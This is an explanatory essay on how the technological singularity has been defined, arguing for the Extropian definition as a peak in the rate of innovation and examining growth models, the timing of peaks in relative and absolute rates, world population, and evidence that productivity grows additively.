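# Defining the technological singularity as a peak in the rate of innovation

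## What do people mean by a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technology changes so fast, or so deeply, that human life afterwards no longer resembles human life before. Most people who use the phrase today are thinking of artificial intelligence that becomes cleverer than its makers and designs still cleverer machines, so that humans can no longer follow or foresee events. The phrase is older than this idea, and writers have applied it to at least nine ideas, some of which don't require superhuman intelligence.

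### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam gave the subject one sentence and did not say which of them chose the word, although later writers usually credit von Neumann. The worry about acceleration dates back at least to 1904, when, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration", extrapolating from the rate at which coal extraction doubled.

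Many people now associate the word "singularity" with a mechanism proposed by the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that the first such machine would exist before 2000. The philosopher David Chalmers, who revived the argument for academic readers, regards it as the core sense of the term. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes this sense from a loose one, in which ever faster change has unpredictable results, and a strict one, in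 which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's mechanism. In an interview excerpted under *Singularity* in the SF Dictionary, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a short article in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that it might arise in a computer, in a large network, in a close pairing of people and machines, or through biological improvement of the human brain.

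Vinge distinguished this from the idea in Ulam's anecdote, where he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was essential, and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also described a world in which his forecast fails. Computer hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the design work, and people enjoy a golden age that is also an end of progress. Vinge would say that the singularity had not happened in that world, but under at least one rival definition it would already have passed.

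The inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition again centred on the speed of change. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years. By his estimate, the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2001. He defined the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Kurzweil also expected superhuman intelligence to emerge and people to merge with it, but he saw this as one more stage of a very long acceleration.

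The differences matter more now that heads of AI companies have begun to announce that the singularity is here. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast in July 2026, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the word as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun that year, by which he meant a drastic increase in the pace of science and technology as a whole (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). AI systems might improve themselves for some time while medicine and materials science advance no faster than before, in which case the first claim would be true and the second false. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, also cites Demis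 Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in May 2026 placed humanity only "in the foothills of the singularity", and observes that these executives use the same words for different positions.

### Nine meanings

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), by Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the fullest attempt to sort out how the term is used. It lists nine meanings found in the literature and picks out three major groups: accelerating change, a horizon of prediction, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. The last column of the table extends this rough grouping to all nine meanings.

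| Meaning | What happens | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Pace of change |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of further technology | Pace of change |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | New kind of mind |
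| Emergence of superintelligence | Something smarter than humans comes into existence | New kind of mind |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee | Limits of prediction |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance with posthumans or AI succeeding humanity | New kind of mind |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis | Pace of change |
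| Inflection point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | Pace of change |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date | Pace of change |

These meanings overlap. An intelligence explosion would presumably speed up everything else, and Sandberg notes that even Vinge's 1993 essay mixes several of the meanings. Writers also disagree about scale and duration. Some picture a single project pulling ahead of the rest of the world, while others picture the whole economy speeding up, and the supposed durations range from the timescales of computers to those of history.

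Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who co-edited a volume of essays on the subject, thinks the disorder is mostly superficial. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) argues that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century includes acceleration, a discontinuity and superintelligence. This fits the best-known versions of the idea, those of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, reasonably well. But it excludes the inflection point, because growth can go from speeding up to slowing down without a discontinuity or superintelligence.

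### Levels, rates and curves

More than half of the meanings in the table concern pace, but "fast" is ambiguous. Suppose a country's yearly output is 100 units in one year and 110, 121 and 133.1 in the next three. These figures are the **level**, written x. The **absolute rate**, x′, is the amount added per year, which here is 10 units, then 11, then 12.1. The **relative rate**, g = x′/x, is that amount as a share of the level from which it started, and it stays at 10 per cent even as the absolute rate rises.

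The **doubling time** is another way to express the relative rate. At 10 per cent a year, output doubles in a little over seven years. For lower rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good estimate. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a January 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten notes that a savings account earning 1 per cent doubles in about 70 years and an economy growing at 3 per cent doubles in about 23. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every 18 months, corresponds to roughly 60 per cent a year.

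Three kinds of growth recur throughout the literature on the singularity. The series above is an example of **exponential growth**, in which the relative rate g stays constant:

x′ = gx, which gives x(t) = x₀e^(gt)

Here x₀ is the starting level and t is the time since the start. The curve keeps getting steeper, but no point on it is special, because its doubling time never changes and any stretch of it, redrawn at a suitable scale, looks like any other.

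In **hyperbolic growth** the relative rate rises with the level. The simplest case is

x′ = ax², which gives x(t) = 1/(a(t* − t))

where a is a constant and t* a fixed date in the future. The curve looks tame for a long time and then climbs towards a vertical wall at t*. Take the same country, with output of 100 and growth of 10 per cent, and let its relative rate rise in proportion to its output. The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the one after that fifteen months. However many doublings follow, together they never take more than ten years, and in year ten the formula gives an infinite output. Mathematicians call a point where a formula gives an infinite or undefined value a singularity, and this is the sense that Felten takes Vinge to have borrowed. Eden traces the metaphor to black holes, and the *Omni* article bears him out.

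**Logistic growth** has a ceiling, K:

x′ = rx(1 − x/K)

The constant r is the relative growth rate when x is tiny compared with K. The curve is S-shaped, growing almost exponentially at first, steepening until the inflection point and then flattening towards the ceiling. Sandberg gives the example of knowledge, where if the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find and the remaining ones become harder to reach.

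The border between exponential and hyperbolic growth is very thin. The appendix to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) tabulates what happens when x′ depends on x in different ways. If x′ is proportional to x, growth is exponential and x is finite at every date. If x′ is proportional to x to the power 1.001, x reaches infinity at a finite date. Between these cases, if x′ equals x multiplied by its logarithm, x outgrows any exponential but never becomes infinite, though squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a singularity. No one could distinguish a power of 1 from a power of 1.001 using real measurements, so the choice between a formula that reaches infinity and one that does not rests more on theory than on data.

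### Why nothing has to become infinite

The ninth meaning is "infinite progress", for which Sandberg listed the proponents as "Few, if any". He found one possible exception in the physicist Frank Tipler's theory that a collapsing universe would reach a state of infinite information at its end, though its inhabitants would never experience reaching that state.

Felten's post explains why the singularity should not be taken as a literal infinity. For the rate of improvement to become infinite, the doubling time must keep shrinking until it reaches zero. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect this of machine intelligence, and he argued that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. Even growth that does so may stay finite. Believers in the singularity mostly agree that the rate would not become infinite. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth rates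 would remain finite, "albeit extraordinarily large", and would only look infinite to people with today's limitations. Chalmers describes AI designers that double their own speed after two years, again after one year, again after six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings occur within four years. He says the laws of physics would stop this process at some point, but that speeding up to the physical limits would be close enough to a singularity to deserve the name.

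A formula that gives an infinite value can still be useful. Sandberg compares growth models with theories of gravity, which also give infinite values in places. Physicists take such a value as a sign that the theory doesn't apply there, but they still trust it elsewhere. Among growth models, several researchers found that a hyperbola fitted the history of world population well, but it has not fitted since about 1970. Something outside the model changed the trend before the date at which the formula predicts an infinite population.

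In the second post of the Princeton CITP series, Felten considered plain exponential growth, in which nothing becomes infinite, and found it too mild to call an "explosion". His savings account grows exponentially, but it will never make him suddenly rich. He also plotted the strength of chess computers over more than thirty years. Their Elo rating, the usual measure of playing skill, had risen in nearly a straight line, even though the hardware and algorithms had improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, he reasoned, Good's feedback loop produces little more than steady progress.

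The chess example is weaker than it looks because the straight line depends on using the Elo scale. A player 100 Elo points ahead should win 64 per cent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by 1.8. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether chess computers improved steadily or explosively depends on whether skill is measured by Elo or by the odds of winning, and the same choice arises with any measure of technological progress.

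Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed the historical premise in a comment under Felten's first post. He wrote that output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. Population once increased by 0.001 per cent a year, later by 0.01, then by 0.1 and then by 1 per cent, so its doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to about 70. Christiano accepted that this cannot go on indefinitely, since progress will slow and resources will run short. He asked how much room is left before that happens, and whether growth could reach 10 per cent a year, or 100, at which point the world economy would double every year. He thought most people would count it as a singularity if growth rates rose very much.

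## Why define the singularity as the time of fastest progress?

If growth cannot speed up for ever, it is presumably fastest at some time. In the 1990s the Extropians called that time the singularity. They were a loose circle around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow created in 1988, and they tended to favour space development, life extension, artificial intelligence and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

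This peak definition comes from the group's FAQ, parts of which survive in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues. A later editor chose these entries and adapted some of them, and the singularity entry has no author's initials. The *Transhuman Page*, an old collection of links by Anders Sandberg, confirms that the FAQ used "singularity" for the time when technology develops fastest. It also lists "What is the Singularity?" by Dani Eder but doesn't connect it to the FAQ, so the definition's author remains uncertain.

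### The argument in the FAQ

The entry is only a few sentences long. Its reasoning has five steps:

1. A new technology, such as agriculture, allows the population to grow.
2. A larger population has more brains at work, so the next technology arrives sooner, and progress accelerates.
3. Fundamental limits, such as those connected with the speed of light and Planck's constant (the number that sets the scale of quantum effects), will slow this growth as technology approaches them.
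4. Therefore there will be a time at which technological progress is most rapid.
5. That time comes once in human history, which makes it a singular event.

"Singular" here means "unique", as in everyday use, and nothing becomes infinite. A longer version of the text, posted on a blog in April 2012, also includes education in the loop, since people who leave peasant farming have more knowledge and more time for new ideas. That version presents the limits as an assumption and places the peak only "probably in the future".

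The feedback loop is stronger than the argument needs. Sandberg summarises a well-known model by the economist Michael Kremer that puts the same loop into equations. Technology, A, improves at a relative rate proportional to the number of people, L, so that A′ = BLA, where B is a constant. Kremer also assumes that people stay at subsistence level, so any gain in output soon turns into more people. These assumptions make L′ proportional to L², which is hyperbolic growth. Without limits, then, the rate of innovation has no peak and becomes infinite at a finite date.

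The loop probably no longer works this way. Rich societies no longer turn extra output into extra people, and more people don't reliably mean faster invention. In a 1998 debate collected in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* by Finney, Hanson and colleagues, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930, while the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. Progress could therefore slow long before technology nears any physical limit, because the supply of new researchers stops growing.

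The FAQ's answer is computers. It estimates that in 1998 the human brain had about 50,000 times the raw power of the computers an employer could buy for the cost of one engineer. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the gap would close in about 32 years, after which total human and machine brainpower would jump. The entry reports 2035 as the most common guess for the "near edge" of the singularity. But progress would start to speed up at that jump, so even if the estimate were right, it would not give the date of the peak.

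### What the limits have to do

A fastest time exists only if the rate of progress eventually falls and stays below a value it once had. A limit on the rate isn't enough. Suppose technology advances by 10 units this year, 15 next year, then 17.5, then 18.75, with the rate closing half the remaining distance to 20 each year. The rate never exceeds 20, but every year is faster than the one before, so no year is the fastest.

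A ceiling on the level of technology prevents yearly progress from rising for ever. If total knowledge can never exceed some amount K, the yearly additions cannot sum to more than K, so they cannot stay above any fixed positive figure for ever. A ceiling on speed may not prevent yearly progress from rising, and the FAQ's two examples are primarily ceilings on speed. Sandberg notes that the volume of space a civilisation can reach in time t is at most 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light. If the level of technology grew in proportion to that volume, the amount added each year would grow as t² and keep rising for ever, while the relative rate would fall as 3/t.

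Sandberg (2018) puts quantum speed limits, which depend on Planck's constant, first among the physical limits to computation. A physical system needs some minimum time to change its state, so any given computer has a top speed. If a civilisation reached that speed and kept computing at it, its rate of computation would plateau.

The same two constants do limit one level, the amount of information that a region of given size and energy can hold. This limit is called the Bekenstein bound. For one kilogram within a radius of one metre, Sandberg's overview puts it at around 10⁴³ bits. He thinks such limits are so loose that they rule out little except infinite storage. He also thinks it isn't obvious that knowledge, culture or pure value has any upper limit.

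The claim that the rate of progress peaks only once is trivial if "peak" means the highest rate ever reached, since there can be only one of those, barring ties. If "peak" means any rise followed by a fall, the claim is unsupported. The FAQ's argument relies on physical limits, which constrain only the end of the curve, so progress could still peak, slump and peak again. In a 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: The non-existence of posthumans*, a contributor who signed as Charlie accepted that new technologies tend to follow an S-curve and level off, but added that more and more new ones keep appearing. When many S-curves with different starting dates are added together, the growth rate of the total can peak once or several times, depending on their spacing and size. The claim of a single peak therefore assumes that technology as a whole behaves like one S-curve.

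### An inflection point in knowledge

Sandberg makes that assumption explicit. He credits the inflection-point meaning to the FAQ and to Theodore Modis, who has applied logistic curves to history. He ties this meaning to his example of a finite stock of useful facts, in which knowledge x follows the logistic equation x′ = rx(1 − x/K), where K is the total that anyone could know. The absolute rate of growth, x′, is zero when x is 0 or K, and it peaks at rK/4 when people know half of everything knowable.

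For Sandberg the singularity would then be the inflection point, a "historically very brief" passage from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one. Calling the passage brief requires a further assumption about r, because the shape of the curve does not determine how long it lasts. The rate stays above half its maximum while knowledge climbs from about 15 to about 85 per cent of the ceiling, which takes about 3.5/r years, or roughly five doubling times of the early, nearly exponential phase. If knowledge doubled every 20 years in that phase, the passage would last about a century, which is short compared with the history of the species but longer than a human life. If it doubled every 2,000 years, the passage would last about 10,000 years.

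The logistic curve also leaves out part of the FAQ's reasoning. Its relative rate never rises, whereas the feedback loop between people and technology makes the relative rate rise with the level. Adding a ceiling K to the loop gives x′ = ax²(1 − x/K), and the absolute rate then peaks when the level reaches two-thirds of K, instead of half as on the logistic curve. Working out the level at which the peak occurs therefore requires knowing both the ceiling and the mechanism of growth.

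### A horizon that moves and a surge that need not end

The FAQ contrasts the peak definition with Vinge's idea. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, progress becomes very rapid and then humankind disappears, as far as the people who missed the event in suspended animation can tell. The FAQ interprets Vinge's singularity as a time horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future, and expects this horizon to recede as people advance. A peak would not recede, because its date is the same for everyone, even if nobody knows it yet.

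Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), and a debate followed on the Extropians' mailing list that year. Michael Lorrey argued there that people who approach the singularity become more intelligent and see further ahead, so the singularity, like a horizon, is always in the future and nobody ever reaches it. Vinge conceded that someone who became greater than human would more properly regard it as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as that from a chimpanzee to a human, and because "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives on the other side. It seems odd, for example, to say that a four-cell embryo's horizon has moved when it grows into a child.

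So the FAQ's description of Vinge is only partly fair. The limit of prediction may recede, but in Vinge's account a definite event causes it. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) identified the transition with the development of creativity and intellect surpassing those of present-day humans. He agrees with the FAQ about infinity, adding that the singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

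In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), Max More, the philosopher who co-founded *Extropy*, distinguished a "surge" from a horizon of prediction and a takeover by runaway AI, and said he expected the surge. In his view, technological progress would keep accelerating and transform the human condition rapidly but without a break, and the rate of change "need not remotely approach infinity". He thought this still deserved the name "singularity" because the transition to a posthuman condition of agelessness and superintelligence would be short by historical standards, and its result would be largely incomprehensible to people today. Different people could be at different stages of the transition at the same time. His best guess for the date was around the middle of this century.

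More's surge differs from a peak because it doesn't require progress to slow down afterwards. If progress sped up tenfold over a few decades and then stayed at the new pace indefinitely, that could count as his surge, but there would be no peak. Inventions per year could also rise to a peak and then fall while people remained mortal and no cleverer than before, which would not be the surge he describes.

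Kurzweil replied that a surge fits exponential growth, which starts slowly and then seems to explode once it passes the "knee of the curve". But no point on an exponential curve is special, and the apparent knee shifts with the vertical scale of the graph, so it cannot mark a date. Stretching the axes does not change the date of an inflection point. This is probably the best reason to prefer the peak definition for anyone who wants a singularity with a definite date but no infinities.

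### Objections

Critics can object that the definition makes a singularity almost certain and is therefore not very informative. Even people who agree on little else expect an eventual slowdown. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is sceptical of Kurzweil's timetable, grants that Kurzweil knows every exponential is really an S-curve or something similar. A peak doesn't even require physical limits, since a war that ended civilisation tomorrow would also leave a fastest year in the past. Jay Scott (2018), in *Rename It the Inflection Point*, infers an S-curve from thermodynamics and the speed of light, then asks whether the turn happened last week or is still 400 years away, which those limits can't settle.

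The reply is that the date of the peak is informative. Someone who puts the peak in 1960 and someone who puts it in 2060 disagree about what the coming decades will be like, and records of growth and invention can support one view over the other. A peak is also not quite inevitable, as the case of endless expansion through space shows. Still, under this definition "there will be a singularity" is no longer an interesting prediction, and the interesting questions are when the peak comes and how large it is.

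The definition is weakest on size, because the FAQ sets no minimum height or sharpness for the peak. If the world's rate of innovation rose by 3% over two centuries and then slowly fell back, the peak year would be a singularity by the FAQ's wording, though nobody would have any reason to notice it. The FAQ presumably assumes a high peak because the loop it describes had been speeding up progress for all of history, but the peak might not be high if the loop can stop working early.

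The definition leaves out superhuman intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote on a mailing list that the singularity is by definition the point when technology improves on human intelligence. He called the version about acceleration "a noncanonical mutant spinoff meme". In an earlier letter to a programmers' magazine, reprinted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he traced how the word's meaning had changed from a mathematical infinity to the centre of a black hole, then to the failure of prediction, and back to infinities. He wrote that charts of world population heading for infinity had nothing to do with smarter minds, but that people easily confused them with Vinge's idea.

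This fails as an argument about who was first, because the conversation Ulam reported in 1958 was about accelerating technology and took place decades before Vinge used the word. It is much better as an argument about importance. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the cause of the change, and in the 1998 debate he reduced his position to two claims, neither of them about speed: that such intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that it would bring progress that is qualitatively less understandable than past advances. A peak in inventions per year would not show whether humans were still doing the inventing, and many people would care more about that than about the number.

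Defenders of the peak definition can answer that it separates the effect, fast progress, from its supposed cause, superhuman intelligence. Vinge also predicted in his 1993 essay that progress would be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drove it. One can test this claim only if the two terms mean different things. Superhuman intelligence is not a sharp criterion either. Damien Sullivan argued on the same list that companies and markets already make things no single mind can grasp, such as a Boeing 747, so a singularity in the sense of superhuman accomplishment had already happened.

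### A stricter version

Most of these problems come from what the FAQ leaves unstated. A stricter definition would name the quantity that peaks, say whether its absolute or relative rate counts, and set a minimum height for the peak, for instance ten times today's rate. If the quantity follows a logistic curve and is still far below its ceiling, a tenfold rise in the absolute rate requires a ceiling about forty times the present level, so the condition amounts to a claim about how much remains to be discovered. No logistic curve can produce a tenfold rise in the relative rate, because the relative rate on such a curve only falls. That would require something like the FAQ's feedback loop, in which growth leads to faster growth.

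How fast innovation must be at its peak to count as a singularity is a matter of taste. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, described the singularity of technological enthusiasts as "a period of extremely rapid growth", which requires fast growth but gives no threshold. In the mailing-list debate, he was unsure whether a doubling time of two years would be enough for Vinge's scenario.

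A condition on width would limit how long the rate may stay above, say, half its maximum. Extropians disagreed widely about this too. In an exchange in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans* (Sandberg, 1998), Dan Clemmensen defended a "spike" lasting days or weeks against Sandberg's "swell", a transition that would be fast by historical standards but might take a decade. On a logistic curve, a peak a decade wide implies that knowledge doubled about every two years beforehand, while a peak three weeks wide implies a doubling time of about four days.

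These conditions address the complaint that the definition is uninformative, since many possible futures would fail them. However, they also mean that the FAQ's proof no longer works. A ceiling on knowledge guarantees that the rate eventually falls, but not that it first rises tenfold or that the high pace lasts less than a lifetime. The definition could also require that superhuman minds cause the peak, which would fit Vinge's view of the singularity. But then a peak in the twentieth century would not count, whatever the growth figures showed, and the question of whether the rate of progress has already peaked would need another name.

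## Do the relative and the absolute rate peak at the same time?

The two rates peak at different times unless growth stops almost overnight. The relative rate usually peaks first, sometimes decades before the absolute rate. Between the two peaks, yearly percentage growth falls while the yearly amount added keeps rising, so growth can correctly be described as either slowing or faster than ever. The peak definition does not specify which rate to use, and the choice can move the date of the singularity by a lifetime or more.

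### Why the relative rate peaks first

Differentiating x′ = gx once more shows whether the absolute rate is itself rising or falling:

x″ = g′x + gx′ = x(g′ + g²)

Here g′ is the speed at which the relative rate changes, and x″ is the speed at which the absolute rate changes. The level x is positive, so x″ has the same sign as the bracket. When the relative rate peaks, g′ is zero and the bracket equals g², which is positive, so the absolute rate is still rising. It stops rising only when g′ = −g², when the relative rate is already falling.

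After the relative rate g peaks, its decline shrinks each year's addition while the growing base enlarges it. The absolute rate peaks when these two effects cancel out, which happens when g′ = −g². The doubling time is about 0.69/g, so at that point it is lengthening by 0.69 years, or a little over eight months, each year. As long as it lengthens more slowly than that, the yearly additions keep growing.

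Suppose the growth rate, g, peaks at 5 per cent a year and then falls by 0.05 percentage points every year. The absolute rate peaks when g² = 0.0005, or g is about 2.24 per cent, some 55 years after the relative peak.

| Years after the relative peak | Relative rate | Level | Absolute rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 3.75% | 299 | 11.2 |
| 55 | 2.25% | 734 | 16.5 |
| 75 | 1.25% | 1,042 | 13.0 |
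| 100 | 0% | 1,218 | 0 |

In this example, the economy or stock of knowledge adds more than three times as much per year when its absolute rate of growth peaks as it did when its percentage growth was highest. Its level peaks last, in year 100.

The length of the gap depends on how quickly the relative rate falls. If it fell by 0.01 percentage points a year, the absolute peak would come 400 years after the relative one. If it fell by 0.25 percentage points a year or more from the start, both rates would peak together. If it settled at 1 per cent instead of falling to zero, the yearly additions would eventually grow by 1 per cent a year indefinitely, so the absolute rate would never peak.

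Once the absolute rate has passed its all-time high, later years add less to a larger level, so the relative rate must also be lower than it was at that high. Proof that the absolute rate has peaked for good would therefore prove that the relative rate has too, but proof that the relative rate has peaked would not show whether the absolute rate has.

### Three dates for world population

World population shows the same sequence. According to Our World in Data, its relative growth rate peaked at 2.3 per cent in 1963 and is now about 0.9 per cent. The total is still rising. The United Nations (2024) expects it to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100.

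The yearly increase peaked between these dates. The growth rate fell from 2.3 to 0.9 per cent over about sixty years, or 0.023 percentage points a year, so the formula puts the absolute peak roughly in the mid-1990s, at a growth rate of about 1.5 per cent. The actual peak, a little over 90 million people a year, came slightly earlier, around 1990, because the growth rate did not fall evenly. Today the population grows by 69 million a year (132 million births minus 63 million deaths), not far below the increase of about 74 million in 1963 (2.3 per cent of some 3.2 billion people).

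Even careful writers often don't say which peak they mean. Ortiz-Ospina (2026) uses "growth" to mean the relative rate in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The absolute rate, the number of people added per year, peaked less than four decades ago. A news site republished the article with a caption saying that the world's population had stopped growing six decades ago, confusing a peak in the growth rate with a peak in population.

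The last of the three dates is the least certain because it is a forecast. According to Our World in Data, the UN's 2019 edition projected that population would reach 10.9 billion by 2100 and still be growing, and the 2022 edition was the first to project a peak this century. John Wilmoth, who directs the UN's population division, put the chance of a peak before 2100 at about 80 per cent, according to bne IntelliNews' *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected*.

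### Three curves with different limits

Nobody has counted technology the way a census counts people, so any estimate of the gap between the peaks depends on which growth curve one assumes. The table compares three curves that describe growth under some kind of limit.

| Curve | Relative rate | Absolute rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic: x′ = rx(1 − x/K) | Falls from the start | Peaks at K/2 |
| Feedback loop with a ceiling: x′ = ax²(1 − x/K) | Peaks at K/2 | Peaks at 2K/3 |
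| Expansion at the speed of light: x proportional to t³ | Falls for ever | Never peaks |

On the logistic curve, the relative rate is r(1 − x/K), which is highest when x is near zero and has halved by the time the absolute rate peaks. By this measure, progress would have been fastest at the very beginning, with the first stone tools, which cannot be what the Extropians had in mind.

With the feedback loop, the relative rate is ax(1 − x/K). It rises while the loop outweighs the effect of the ceiling and falls afterwards, peaking when the level x is half the ceiling K. From there, the level has to grow by only a third before the absolute rate peaks. If the relative rate peaks at 5 per cent, this takes about six years, compared with 55 in the earlier example, and the relative rate is still above 4.4 per cent when the absolute rate peaks. In this case, choosing the wrong rate would hardly change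 the date of the singularity.

The third curve describes endless expansion through space. If technology grew in proportion to the volume within reach, its doubling time would lengthen by just under three months a year. The absolute rate would never peak, because that requires the doubling time to lengthen by eight months a year. The same is true if technology grows as any power of time greater than one. For powers below one, the absolute rate falls from the beginning.

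In the border case, the power is exactly one and growth follows a straight line. The absolute rate is constant, the doubling time lengthens by 0.69 years every year, and the condition g′ = −g² holds at every moment. There is some evidence that productivity in rich countries has grown this way for decades.

### Does productivity add or multiply?

The evidence comes mainly from Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University. In *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022), he studied total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital and the economists' usual indirect measure of technology. Nobody observes it directly. Economists write output as

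Y = A·C^α·L^(1−α)

where C is capital, L is hours worked and α is about 0.3. They measure output, capital and hours, and whatever those inputs can't account for is A, the productivity term. Textbooks since Robert Solow's work in the 1950s have assumed that A grows by a roughly constant percentage a year. Philippon tested this against the alternative that it grows by a constant amount.

Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983 who both have American productivity data going back to 1947. George assumes that productivity grows by a constant percentage each year, while Daniela assumes that it grows by a constant amount, and each extends their own trend to 2019. Up to 1983 the two trends fit about equally well, so Philippon thinks only forecasts beyond the fitted years can separate the models. After 1983 George's curve climbs far above the actual figures, while Daniela's line stays close to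 them. With productivity set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was 2.45 per cent at first, but once the index had doubled, after about forty years, the same step was only half as large in percentage terms. Economists have long puzzled over this fall in percentage growth, but on Daniela's view there was no slowdown, because productivity kept rising by the same amount each year.

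The result holds across countries and starting dates. Philippon made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries between 1890 and 2019, using only earlier data, and the straight line was more accurate than the exponential in every country. On average, the exponential's errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger. Taiwan is a good test because its productivity rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, so any upward curve should be easy to see, but the rise was close to a straight line.

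A single straight line does not fit productivity over centuries. Philippon finds that the yearly addition became larger after breaks in Britain, between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830, and in the United States, around 1930. He connects these breaks with technologies that spread through the whole economy, such as electricity. With productivity set to 1 in 1890, the American break raised the yearly addition from 0.017 to 0.057. The relative rate therefore peaked at about 3.3 per cent in the 1930s, just after the break, and has since fallen below 1 per cent. The absolute rate has stayed on a plateau for some ninety years, so it has no single peak after the break.

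Output per hour behaves differently from productivity even in Philippon's model. When productivity rises, firms invest in more capital, and the gains from productivity and capital multiply. Output per worker therefore grows by a larger amount each year (around $1,560 per full-time worker in about 2010). As with expansion through space, the absolute rate never peaks, while the relative rate falls indefinitely towards zero.

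A follow-up, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), let the trend in each model drift over time and calculated how far the data should shift someone who began 90 per cent confident in the exponential model. The American data barely changed that person's confidence until about 1970, but by the end of the series in 2022 the weight on the additive model was close to 100 per cent. Solow's data, from 1909 to 1949, could not have distinguished the models, because the jump in the 1930s made a straight line look curved. The additive model also gave better forecasts in all but one of the 23 countries, and professional forecasters' ten-year predictions since 1992 were closer to it than to the exponential model.

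### Objections to additive growth

David Weil, an economist at Brown University, does not believe that productivity grows only by addition. In the New York Times column *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, he points out that next year's inventor will work in a better lab because of this year's inventions. Philippon answers that such help can stop after one step. A microscope leads to a new molecule and the molecule to better health, but growth compounds only if the molecule also helps to build the next microscope.

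Philippon supports this with a thought experiment. If the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, growth by constant percentages would make output per hour today twice as high, while growth by constant amounts would make GDP only about 15 per cent higher. He finds the first result wildly implausible, and it does seem too large. But this is an argument against full compounding, and Weil's example of the better lab requires only a little compounding.

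Weil also sees no reason for the yearly addition to stay fixed, since it depends on how hard the remaining problems are and how much research people do. Philippon's model does not explain why it would stay fixed. If discoveries simply add up and the number of researchers grows, the yearly additions should grow too, unless each researcher contributes less.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, raises two other doubts in *Additive Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2022). The first is that GDP in advanced economies, unlike productivity, appeared to grow exponentially until recently. However, *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (Lange, Pütz and Kopp, 2016) compared linear and exponential models of GDP per head in 18 mature economies from 1960 to 2013, and its results cast doubt on exponential growth there too. Cowen's second, more damaging doubt is that productivity is a residual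 that depends on a somewhat arbitrary line between innovation and investment. If more new technology now arrives inside the machines that firms buy, statisticians will attribute its contribution to capital, and measured productivity will lag behind actual innovation.

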